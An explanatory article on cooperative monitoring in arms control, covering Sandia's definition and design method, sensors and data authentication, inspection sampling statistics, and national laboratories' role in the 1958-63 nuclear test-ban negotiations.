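# Cooperative monitoring and the role of national laboratories in arms-control technical diplomacy

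## What is cooperative monitoring, and which institutions carry it out?

Cooperative monitoring is a way for states that distrust one another to check compliance with an agreement between them. The parties agree in advance what information to collect, gather it with equipment that each side can examine, and share the results. The practice grew out of nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and its advocates have since proposed using it for borders, trade and pollution. Much of the equipment came from national laboratories, the state-funded research bodies that design and maintain nuclear weapons. Their scientists also advise negotiators, join inspections, and have at times kept talking to colleagues in a rival state when the two governments were barely speaking. Such work by scientists and engineers in support of agreements between states is called technical diplomacy.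 Since about 2023, researchers have also asked whether the same methods could check compliance with limits on artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China.

### The definition

The fullest definition comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons-engineering laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Biringer, Olsen and colleagues (1997), in *Cooperative Monitoring and Its Role in Regional Security*, define cooperative monitoring as "the obtaining and sharing of agreed information among the parties to an agreement". They add that the technology must be shareable, meaning that the sensors and the equipment that displays and analyses the data must be unclassified and exportable to every party. All parties must have equal access to the data the system collects. There should also be a procedure for handling anomalies, which are readings that would not be expected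 if a party were keeping the agreement, so that the parties can ask about a puzzling reading before it contributes to a crisis.

Each condition removes a particular suspicion. If a sensor is secret, the host state cannot know what else it records. If only one party sees the readings, the other must take its word for them. The anomaly procedure matters because equipment breaks. A camera loses power or a seal tears in handling, and without an agreed way to ask about such faults, they look like cheating.

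The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, comes close to the pattern. Its members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Biringer, in *The Role of Cooperative Monitoring in Regional Security*, cites these jointly operated flights as an example of monitoring that needs the consent of the state being overflown. Members could use only sensor types that any member could buy, every member could obtain copies of the images, and a standing commission took up disputes. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

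Usage elsewhere is looser. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses the term for monitoring that treaty parties do jointly, with shared facilities or technology or with inspectors from each side present. The term can also cover any monitoring that a state does not do with its own satellites and listening posts, which would include almost every inspection. Biringer and colleagues are not strict either, since their examples include formal treaty verification systems, not all of which give every party the data. The Sandia conditions are probably best treated as a standard for designers to aim at, not as a test that every real system passes.

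### Watching alone, watching together, and judging

Long before states agreed to monitor together, they relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and other technical collection, operated without the other side's help. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 depended on these means alone. The United States and the Soviet Union had first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). The two countries instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory with radionuclide sensors and other intelligence.

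Satellite surveillance differs from cooperative monitoring legally as much as technically. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, points out that the United States and Russia would run their satellites with or without a treaty because they want the intelligence, while on-site inspections take place only under a treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. They still have their satellites, but they no longer have the right to visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile.

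Cooperative monitoring supplements national means. Biringer and colleagues expect each state to judge compliance from all the information it has, shared and private. Cooperation mainly adds access, such as letting an inspector enter a building that a satellite can photograph only from above. The two approaches can also be combined. Under START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, each party had to take the covers off its missile silos on request and leave them off for a set period, so that the other's satellites could confirm what type of missile was inside. UNIDIR lists this separately from cooperative monitoring, as a "cooperative measure", in which one side makes the other's monitoring easier.

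Both kinds of monitoring only produce data. Verification is the process of using those data to decide whether the other party is keeping the agreement. In Woolf's account, it starts with the treaty text, which defines compliance, and proceeds through collection and analysis to an evaluation by political leaders, who must also decide how to respond if they suspect a breach. Analysts can reduce the uncertainty but seldom remove it, so the leaders must decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. Inspectors do not make that decision. The former American negotiator Edward Ifft explains in *Witness for the Prosecution* that a team in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This keeps inspections less confrontational, and the team has seen only what was in front of it during its visit.

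The dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows that countries can agree on what monitoring has detected and still disagree about whether it violates a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new large early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward, because one in the interior could help to run a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one being built well inland. The Soviet Union did not dispute that the radar existed, but argued that its purpose was to track objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would include Krasnoyarsk. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, treat the radar as a clear violation of doubtful military value, on a site that Moscow had apparently chosen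 for convenience. Washington still pressed the case hard, and the accusation helped the Reagan administration to answer opponents of its own missile-defence programme. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach.

A confidence-building measure need not limit anything, so there may be no limit to verify. The term comes from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to give one another three weeks' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. They could still hold exercises of any size, but the notice made an exercise harder to mistake for an attack. States can take such steps alone or by agreement. Cooperative monitoring can support these steps as readily as it supports a treaty on weapons; Open Skies, for example, capped no weapons.

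### Arms-control verification and nuclear safeguards

No outside body has ever decided whether the United States and Russia were complying with their bilateral arms-control treaties. Each side collected and analysed the evidence and reached its own judgement. The treaties also created joint commissions, but only as places to raise complaints and work out technical fixes. Podvig and Woolf find that these commissions worked when both governments wanted to avoid a political dispute.

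The two sides mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributed warheads to them by agreed rules. Mayhew and colleagues describe the method negotiators built up in the 1980s, in which the parties regularly exchange data on every item the treaty limits and follow each one from its entry into the accounts until its destruction or conversion. They then check a selection of the entries by satellite, by short-notice inspection and, in some treaties, by permanent monitoring at the gate of a missile factory. Nobody expected these checks to catch every violation. The American test has been whether the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Significance depends on the size of the arsenal, and Mayhew and colleagues note that a hidden tenth matters far more when the declared total is 100 warheads than when it is 4,000.

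A different institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), applies safeguards to civilian nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. It likens the core of the work to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a plant's books with what the state has reported, then confirm that the material is there by counting items, weighing them and measuring their radiation. They also take swipe samples of dust, which can reveal undeclared work. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field during 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

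The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, though the Arms Control Association notes that all five have volunteered some civilian sites. IAEA inspectors therefore do not count American or Chinese warheads. Arms-control treaties between nuclear rivals work by reciprocity instead, so a state that wants to inspect its rival's bases closely must open its own to the same degree.

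Safeguards also differ from arms-control inspection in who judges compliance. The agency itself draws yearly conclusions about most of the states with an agreement in force and reports them to its Board of Governors. Its task is harder in one respect, because it must consider whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. It learned this in 1991, when the discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq exposed the weakness of a system that had looked mainly at declared material in declared places. Arms-control inspectors have concentrated on whether the declared weapons match the declaration. They also work closer to military secrets, whereas safeguards inspectors mostly have to protect commercial ones. Mayhew and colleagues give the rule of thumb for arms-control visits as "everything not explicitly allowed is banned".

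Biringer and colleagues at Sandia suggested a somewhat different arrangement from these two. In their sketch of a scheme for power reactors in Northeast Asia, neighbouring states might share fuel accounts that normally only the IAEA sees. Cooperative monitoring would therefore give a worried neighbour the data, whereas safeguards give it only the agency's conclusion.

### The national laboratories

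The national laboratories that matter in arms control are mostly those that design, maintain or verify nuclear weapons, because people who have built a warhead know what it weighs, what radiation it gives off and how somebody might fake one. Many other national laboratories have nothing to do with weapons.

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. Lawrence Livermore, in California, has competed with it since 1952, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts that turn a nuclear device into a usable weapon. The federal government owns all three, and private contractors run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, funds and directs the weapons work. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. 89233218CNA000001* hires Triad National Security to manage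 Los Alamos. Triad's members include the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the Battelle Memorial Institute, and its contract runs to November 2028, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Complex PEPs PERs* lists the operators of the other two as Lawrence Livermore National Security and, for Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary called National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia. The scientists are therefore company employees, not civil servants, but the government sets each laboratory's mission and keeps an office on site to supervise.

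Britain has moved away from that model. A consortium led by Lockheed Martin used to run AWE, the former Atomic Weapons Establishment, at Aldermaston in Berkshire. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence took full ownership of the company, and it now funds and directs the work.

Russia's two design institutes are in closed towns that Soviet maps omitted. The Institute of Experimental Physics at Sarov, once code-named Arzamas-16, produced the first Soviet bomb. The Institute of Technical Physics at Snezhinsk, once Chelyabinsk-70, opened in 1955 as its rival. Both belong to Rosatom, the state corporation that also runs Russia's nuclear power stations. The president appoints Rosatom's head, and the state pays for the institutes' weapons work through defence orders.

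The China Academy of Engineering Physics, with its main site at Mianyang in Sichuan, is the only body in China that researches, develops and produces nuclear weapons under the state plan, according to *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund*, a Chinese article about a basic research programme. The state owns and funds the academy, but it is harder to establish who directs it day to day. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, traced the line of command through the army's General Armaments Department to the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. But China abolished that department in its 2016 military reorganisation, and the present arrangement is less clear from outside.

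These laboratories are not neutral, because each works for one of the states that want to check each other's conduct. A Russian host, for example, will not trust an American sensor from Sandia until Russian engineers have taken it apart.

### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify contacts between states by who takes part. In Track 1, officials talk to officials and can commit their governments, as the American and Russian delegations did when they negotiated New START in Geneva. Track 2 involves only private people, such as academics and retired officials, who can propose ideas freely because nothing they say binds anyone. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. Track 1.5 brings together serving officials and private experts, with the officials usually speaking for themselves. Mayhew and colleagues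 describe a workshop that roughly fits Track 1.5, in which a non-governmental centre in Vienna had 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers, from states with and without nuclear weapons, practise negotiating warhead verification for three days.

Weapons scientists do not fit this scheme well. Physicists from Livermore or Snezhinsk cannot sign anything on a government's behalf, but they are hardly private citizens either, since they know state secrets and need official permission to meet foreign colleagues. Contacts between laboratories can be effectively Track 1 when governments order them, and much less formal when the scientists propose them.

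Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, founded in 1994, trains foreign officials and technical experts, many of them from regions in conflict, in how to monitor an agreement. Its main sponsors are the Department of Energy and the NNSA. Visitors can try out monitoring equipment in a demonstration area, and Biringer notes that nothing there is classified.

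## How is a cooperative monitoring system designed?

Biringer and colleagues describe a four-step method used at Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center. The parties settle the context, write an agreement, work out which parts of it they can measure, and only then compare monitoring equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cooperative Monitoring* (2008) sets out the same steps, which shows that Sandia kept the method for at least a decade.

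### From a worry to a sensor

The context covers the topic, the scope (which region, which parties, for how long) and the goals, which determine how much monitoring is worth having. Pregenzer, Vannoni and Biringer (1996) point out in *Cooperative Monitoring of Regional Security Agreements* that a rigorous system may be premature if the main aim is to get neighbours talking.

The agreement turns the goals into objectives and provisions. An objective might be to limit a weapon, or merely to exchange information. The provisions specify which objects the agreement controls, at what point in their life control begins, and how often the parties must report. They must also allow for verification. Pregenzer and colleagues see no point in designing a monitoring system for a treaty that bans the production of something but doesn't provide for verification.

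The next step is to choose the parameters to monitor. An observable is an object, activity or movement that the parties can monitor, and a signature is a measurable characteristic that lets a sensor recognise it. If an agreement bars military vehicles from a valley, a truck is an observable, and its weight, its heat and the ground vibration it causes are signatures.

The last step is to compare monitoring options, such as inspectors, unattended sensors, cameras and aircraft. Inspectors may visit once at the start to confirm the declarations, and later on a regular schedule or at short notice when another party challenges the host. They may also visit to confirm that the host has destroyed an item.

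Biringer and colleagues expect the parties to revise the agreement when they find that they cannot monitor its terms, although the diagram of the framework runs in one direction. The limits of monitoring can make a ban broader. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil, which had both run nuclear weapons programmes, agreed to prohibit both weapons tests and "peaceful" nuclear explosions because, as Pregenzer and colleagues explain, nobody could tell the two apart.

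The same limits can narrow what an agreement promises, as when the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. A similar problem arises at plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, where the possible accounting error is put at 1% by Biringer and colleagues. If a plant separated a tonne of plutonium a year, the error could reach 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Biringer and colleagues suggest that a first agreement could instead promise that the plant handles only high burn-up fuel, which has spent a long time in a reactor. Plutonium from this fuel contains more plutonium-240 and is less desirable for weapons, and an instrument that analyses gamma rays can check the isotopes continuously. The agreement would still leave a real gap, because even this plutonium could be used in a weapon.

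### A reactor agreement for Northeast Asia

In 1997, Biringer and colleagues applied the method to Japan, China, the two Koreas and possibly Russia. China worried about Japan's plutonium, Japan and South Korea objected to Russian dumping of nuclear waste at sea, and North Korea's nuclear programme alarmed its neighbours. The Sandia team proposed starting with light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. Japan, China and South Korea already ran them, and an international consortium had promised two to North Korea. Each state would therefore open roughly the same kind of plant to the others. Russia's four reactors in its far north-east were old and had a different design, so the proposal left them out.

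The agreement would have three objectives: to show that nobody was diverting fuel to weapons, that the plants were safe, and that their radioactive releases were normal. It would require the parties to share data on each.

One of the most useful signatures to monitor is a reactor's heat output. Operators of a light-water reactor cannot reach the fuel while the reactor is producing power, so they must shut it down to refuel. A state that wanted plutonium for weapons would prefer to remove the fuel early, at low burn-up, which would require extra shutdowns. A continuous record of the reactor's thermal power would show them. The same record can help identify safety problems, because erratic output can be a sign of poor maintenance.

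For each objective the team sketched a milder and a stricter way to monitor:

| Concern | What the host wants to show | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | The reactor did not produce low burn-up fuel | Exchange refuelling records, backed by remote readings of thermal power | Video of the refuelling area, triggered by activity, plus authenticated thermal data |
| Safety | Staff run the plant safely | Exchange training records and visits by operators | Monitor signs of outages and the state of the backup safety systems |
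| Effluents | Releases are normal | Measure radioactivity in air and water outside the site | Measure radiation in the chimney stack and the cooling system |

The milder measures rely heavily on documents the host has written. They are meant to let operators get to know their neighbours and find out whether the political benefit outweighs the inconvenience. The stricter measures mostly put instruments inside the plant or give outsiders the readings from instruments already there.

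*Promoting Nuclear Cooperation in East Asia* (Olsen and Lincoln, 1997) develops the same example and shows how the choice depends on what the data are for. Monthly reports sent by post arrive weeks after the measurement, which is soon enough to test a computer model of how radioactivity spreads but too late to warn of an accident. A warning would require automatic transmission. A detector that only counts gamma rays is adequate for public safety and reveals nothing about activity inside a plant. One that also measures the energy of each ray can identify the isotopes and may help to show where they came from, which makes it both more informative and more intrusive.

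### Protecting the data and the sensors

It would cost little to send a neighbouring state the coolant temperature already displayed in a reactor's control room, but the operator could change the figure first. Data authentication is the usual way to detect such changes. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading and sends both to the recipient, who checks that they match. If anybody has altered the reading on the way, they will not. If the code also covers the time and a serial number, the host cannot pass off last week's readings as current.

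Authenticating data becomes harder as more parties join. If five states shared one secret key, any of them could forge data and pass them off as another's. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the sensor signs its data with a private key that nobody else holds, and every party can verify the signature with the public key. Baldwin warns in *Technical Implementation of Nuclear Nonproliferation Cooperation to Complement IAEA Safeguards* that a system built for two states may not be acceptable once a third joins, unless its designers planned for that from the start.

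Encryption scrambles the data so that outsiders cannot read them. A host may dislike encryption because it cannot tell whether a scrambled message leaving its reactor contains only the agreed readings. Designers can leave the readings unencrypted and add only an authentication code, or they can encrypt the readings and give the host the means to decrypt them. Where the reading is secret, as with a warhead's radiation, inspectors need an information barrier, which releases only a limited answer such as yes or no.

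Authentication codes do not protect the sensor itself. If someone holds a heater against a thermometer, the false temperature will still carry a valid code. Designers therefore add tamper indication, which does not prevent interference but leaves evidence of it. Examples include a sealed housing with a switch inside and a loop of optical fibre that stops carrying light when cut.

Sandia had combined these features in a trial system installed at several sites, including the Barsebäck power reactor in Sweden. As Biringer and colleagues describe it, microwave sensors detected movement above the reactor pool and in the lift that carried fuel casks, and a camera then took pictures for as long as the movement lasted. Each sensor identified itself with an authentication code and could report tampering or a fault. Swedish regulators and Sandia could both collect the data by telephone.

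Before relying on such a system, designers carry out a vulnerability assessment to look for ways to defeat it. Several features of the trial system can be understood as defences against simple attacks. The equipment had batteries in case someone cut the power, and if someone cut the telephone line, the processor could store up to 10,000 events until the connection returned. Moving the fuel outside the camera's view is harder to rule out. The camera covered all the places where the engineers expected a cask to be, but a cheat would look for a place they had not expected. Biringer and colleagues thought the Swedish installation provided a "very modest degree of transparency", useful mainly against large-scale diversion.

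### Different sensors for different jobs

Sensors can detect that something is there, screen it to narrow down what it might be, or identify it. Cheap sensors are usually enough for detection, but identification generally requires a camera or a person.

A system in the Sinai desert did all three. After the 1973 war between Israel and an Arab coalition, the United States agreed to watch two mountain passes that an army would have to use to cross the peninsula. Pregenzer and colleagues list the equipment. Seismic sensors in the ground could detect a vehicle at 500 metres and a person at 50 metres. A long enough disturbance switched on a microphone, which had a shorter range but helped to distinguish vehicles from people. Magnetic sensors could detect a person with a rifle at three or four metres. Cables under the roads registered weight, and pairs of infrared beams showed which way something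 was moving. Television cameras covered places that were not visible from the watch stations. The Americans sent the results to Israel and Egypt at the same time, so neither had to rely on the other.

Using sensors that detect different physical effects helps because a sandstorm that blinds a camera does not affect a buried cable, and an intruder who can fool one type of sensor must still fool the others. But each added sensor costs money and needs maintenance. The Americans removed an infrared imager meant for use in dust and fog because it was too unreliable. The whole operation, including staff and hardware, had cost $92.7 million by the time the system shut down in January 1980.

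In addition to the financial cost, Olsen and Lincoln consider the host's loss of control over information, which might expose commercial secrets or a plant's security arrangements, or simply embarrass the government. More intrusive monitoring leaves fewer ways to cheat but reveals more about the host, so designers have to balance the host's exposure against the system's vulnerability to cheating.

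### How many items to inspect

Where a state declares many similar items, such as fuel assemblies in a store, inspectors can save effort by checking a random sample. Suppose there are *N* declared items, *D* of them break the rules, and the inspector examines *n*. If the inspector always recognises a violating item, the chance of finding at least one is:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

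The probability that a random sample misses every violation is the number of possible samples that contain no violation, divided by the number of all possible samples. If 5 of 100 items violate the rules and the inspector samples 20, the host escapes detection only if all five are among the 80 uninspected items. The chance of that is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32%, so the inspector has about a 68% chance of finding at least one violation. Inspecting 45 items raises this to about 95%.

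| Violating items among 100 | Chance of detection, 20 inspected | Chance of detection, 45 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 95% |
| 15 | 97% | More than 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating but poor at finding a single forbidden item. This makes it much less suited to a total ban than to an agreement in which only a large violation would matter.

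The IAEA bases the number of items it inspects on the amount of material whose theft it needs to detect. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos, gives the example of a power station with 100 assemblies of low-enriched uranium. Each contains 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency's threshold for this material is 75 kilograms, so a thief would have to empty at least 15 assemblies. The agency uses an approximate formula for the sample size, *n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the total number of assemblies, *D* is the number the thief would have to empty, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing the theft. For this material the agency accepts a 50% chance, which gives a sample of only five. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium it wants a 90% chance of detection. The approximation errs on the side of caution,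 but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that it never adds more than three unnecessary items in the cases relevant to safeguards.

A thief might take a little from many assemblies instead of emptying a few. The inspector's sample would then be more likely to include a tampered assembly, but the inspector would need a more precise measurement to detect the smaller loss. IAEA experts calculate the chance of detection for a range of such strategies and report the lowest, according to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021). That figure applies only to declared items, so it leaves out an assembly hidden in another building.

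### False alarms and anomalies

Measurements have errors, so some correctly declared items will seem not to match their declarations. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* explains that IAEA inspectors compare each measured value with the declared one and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but allows larger thefts to go undetected.

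If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest items and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* inspections of an honest host is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 18% for 20 items and 36% for 45. Increasing the sample from 20 to 45 therefore doubles the chance of accusing an honest host, while raising the chance of catching a cheat from 68% to 95%.

The probability that an alarm indicates cheating also depends on how likely cheating was beforehand. Suppose the inspecting state sees a one in ten chance that the host has 5 violating items and a nine in ten chance that it has none. An alarm in a sample of 45 raises the probability of cheating only to about 23%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. If the inspector then measures the flagged items again with an independent test of the same quality, and at least one fails again, the probability rises to about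 96%. Repeating the measurement with the same faulty detector would add much less information, which is another reason to use more than one type of sensor.

Sensors that run continuously produce far more alarms. Pregenzer and colleagues report that sensors in the Sinai went off about 200 times a day. Almost every alarm had an innocent cause, such as a supply truck, a low-flying aircraft, an animal or a Bedouin traveller. A system that treated every alarm as a possible attack would have been worse than no system at all.

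A sensible procedure for anomalies starts by checking whether the sensor reported a fault and whether another sensor picked up the same event. If these checks don't explain the reading, the other party asks the host for an explanation, and both can look at the same data. The next step might be a new measurement or a visit. The anomaly goes to a joint commission, and then to politicians, only if it remains unexplained. Baldwin adds that the parties need a separate line of communication for such questions, in case the monitoring network itself has failed.

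Hungary and Romania planned for disputes in their 1991 agreement on flights over each other's territory. Technicians from both countries developed the film together and each side kept a set, so they could not argue over whose pictures were genuine. A commission dealt with problems in running the flights, while disagreements about what the pictures showed went to ministers. In the Sinai, the violations that the American mission reported were minor and unintended, and the parties settled them easily. This record is encouraging, but it does not show how well the procedure would have worked against deliberate cheating.

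### Confidence and politics

A government can calculate that it has a 95% chance of catching a certain violation. Whether 95% is enough depends on how dangerous the violation would be and on what the government thinks of its rival. Biringer and colleagues write that "confidence is as much a political issue as a technical one", and they consider it critical to a monitoring system's success that national leaders set the right tone and are willing to be open.

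Politics favoured monitoring in the Sinai because Egypt and Israel both wanted the Americans there, and after some initial suspicion the monitoring became routine. Pregenzer and colleagues call the confidence it created a major contributor to the peace agreement of 1979. They may be right, though two governments already moving towards peace would also have found monitoring easier to accept. Baldwin argues that designers should not assume trust at the outset, because the system is supposed to produce it, and that the arrangement must be able to survive periods of bad relations.

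In Northeast Asia, obtaining the equipment was easier than putting cooperative monitoring into practice. Sandia's sensors were already on sale and cleared for export in 1997. The consortium building two reactors in North Korea abandoned them unfinished in 2006. Japan's atomic energy agency developed remote monitoring for its experimental Joyo reactor, with American help, and held workshops for neighbouring countries. But JAEA (2016) described the agency as only then moving from a "study phase" towards an "implementation phase". Its website for sharing information had opened the year before.

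## What do national laboratories do before, during and after arms-control talks?

National laboratories choose sensors fairly late in their work on an agreement. Years earlier, governments ask them whether they could detect a violation at all. Laboratory staff then advise negotiators, test equipment and train inspectors, and long after the signing, governments still ask them to explain puzzling measurements. The laboratories influence every stage, but others make the formal decisions.

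### From the first estimate to the last measurement

In early 1958 the American government appointed a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to advise the National Security Council on whether the United States could police a ban on nuclear tests. Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists members from Los Alamos, Livermore, the Air Force, the Pentagon and the CIA. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the panel concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The panel also judged that a ban would bring large political advantages at little risk, though it included no diplomats. Richards and Zavales see a lasting problem in asking technical experts to settle a partly political question.

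In the United States the work is usually divided as follows:

| Stage | What the laboratories do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing options | Estimate what a proposal would detect and how a party could cheat | The president, with the National Security Council |
| Advising negotiators | Explain the technical effect of draft terms | Diplomats, under instructions from the White House |
| Building equipment | Design it, test it and try to defeat it | The agencies that pay for it, and the other party, which must accept it |
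| Training inspectors | Teach measurement on real materials and mock sites | The inspecting body, such as the IAEA or a defence agency |
| Supporting inspections | Supply specialists and maintain instruments | The inspection team's leader, within the rights the treaty grants |
| Analysing data | Interpret signals and samples | Intelligence agencies assess, and political leaders judge compliance |

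Some laboratory advisers become diplomats. C. Paul Robinson ran the weapons programme at Los Alamos before he led the American delegation at the nuclear testing talks of the late 1980s. More often, the scientists support the negotiators. Livermore specialists contributed technical work to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), the interim report of a review ordered by Congress.

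The review describes what five laboratories contribute. Sandia makes tags and seals for treaties, and optical sensors for the satellites that watch for nuclear explosions. Los Alamos also works on satellite sensors, and has given the IAEA specialised training for more than 50 years. Livermore is strong in detecting underground tests, and its experts have supported inspection teams in Iraq and North Korea. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, has a research reactor and a plant for processing irradiated material, where researchers can study the signals such facilities give off. Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, measures minute traces of radioactivity in an underground laboratory, partly to check compliance with the test ban.

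Much of this work serves national technical means. After the 1963 test ban, the United States relied on its Vela satellites, which carried sensors from Los Alamos and Sandia (Reinhardt, *National Laboratory Roles Beyond Deterrence*, 2014). The Air Force unit that watches for foreign nuclear tests still gives the laboratories a list of its research needs for the next 20 years. The same laboratory may therefore help design both shared and secret sensors.

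### Geneva, 1958

President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed in spring 1958 that experts should meet to discuss how to detect nuclear tests. The Soviet side thought the meeting would work out the details of a ban that was already coming, but the Americans wanted to find out whether a ban was feasible. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. The American delegation consisted of three physicists, with advisers and a few junior observers from the State Department, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

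The experts soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and in the oceans. Underground explosions were much harder to detect, because only seismic waves would reveal them and earthquakes produce seismic waves too. The one accepted way to tell them apart was by the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Noise can easily hide this first movement when the signal is weak. The experts also had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada the year before.

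The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, worked out an American alternative. They wanted to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, with five stations recording a clear first motion from each event, and calculated that this would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The conference endorsed a system based on Penney's plan but did not settle who could order an inspection.

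The agreement didn't last long. In January 1959 American diplomats announced that, based on new underground tests, the Geneva system would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero.

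Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 to argue about the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, uses the verbatim records to show how much turned on the choice of data points. The Soviet seismologists excluded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept them. The two sides then fitted different relations between an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* and its yield *Y* in kilotons:

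$$M_{\text{US}} = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y \qquad\qquad M_{\text{USSR}} = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

The American formula gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviet formula gives it 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this modest difference had a large effect on estimates of how many earthquakes worldwide would exceed that magnitude each year. The Americans estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000.

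A relation that seismologists reported for the Nevada site in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, about halfway between the two sides' figures. A later relation for the main Soviet test site gives 4.45, because the same explosion produces a stronger signal there. If the magnitude scales are comparable, tests at that site were easier to detect than even the Soviet delegation had argued.

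Barth finds that every scientist's position at these talks matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He finds no sign that the US government told its scientists to exaggerate the difficulties, or that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. Apparently, honest experts can divide along national lines when limited data leave room for judgement.

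### Three inspections or seven

Diplomats spent the following years arguing about how many unexplained seismic events inspectors could visit. The United States at first wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. In 1960 it accepted an annual quota and asked for about 20 inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and a year later offered two or three again.

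Better data had meanwhile made the American demand for inspections look too high. Seismologists reduced their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which perhaps 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The American negotiator Arthur Dean lowered the request to eight to ten inspections. Khrushchev believed Dean had said two to four, and Kennedy (1963) tried to correct the misunderstanding in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*.

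The same letter discusses a Pugwash conference proposal for sealed automatic stations, known as "black boxes". Khrushchev had thought that the proposal was British and that the United States had accepted it. Kennedy replied that the American scientists who signed it had spoken only for themselves, and that none of them was a seismologist. The black boxes did enter the official talks, but the two sides disagreed there too, with the Americans wanting seven on Soviet soil and the Soviet side offering three.

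By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, according to a chronology in Time. The sampling formula for inspections gives a rough idea of how much the remaining gap between three and seven mattered. Suppose that 15 events stayed unidentified in a year, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that a visit always exposed a secret test. If one of the 15 was a test, three inspections would find it with a probability of 20% and seven with 47%. If three were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 52% with three inspections and 88% with seven. The four extra inspections therefore mattered, especially against a single test. But inspectors would not have chosen at random, and a government planning a series of tests would have faced a serious risk of detection even with three inspections.

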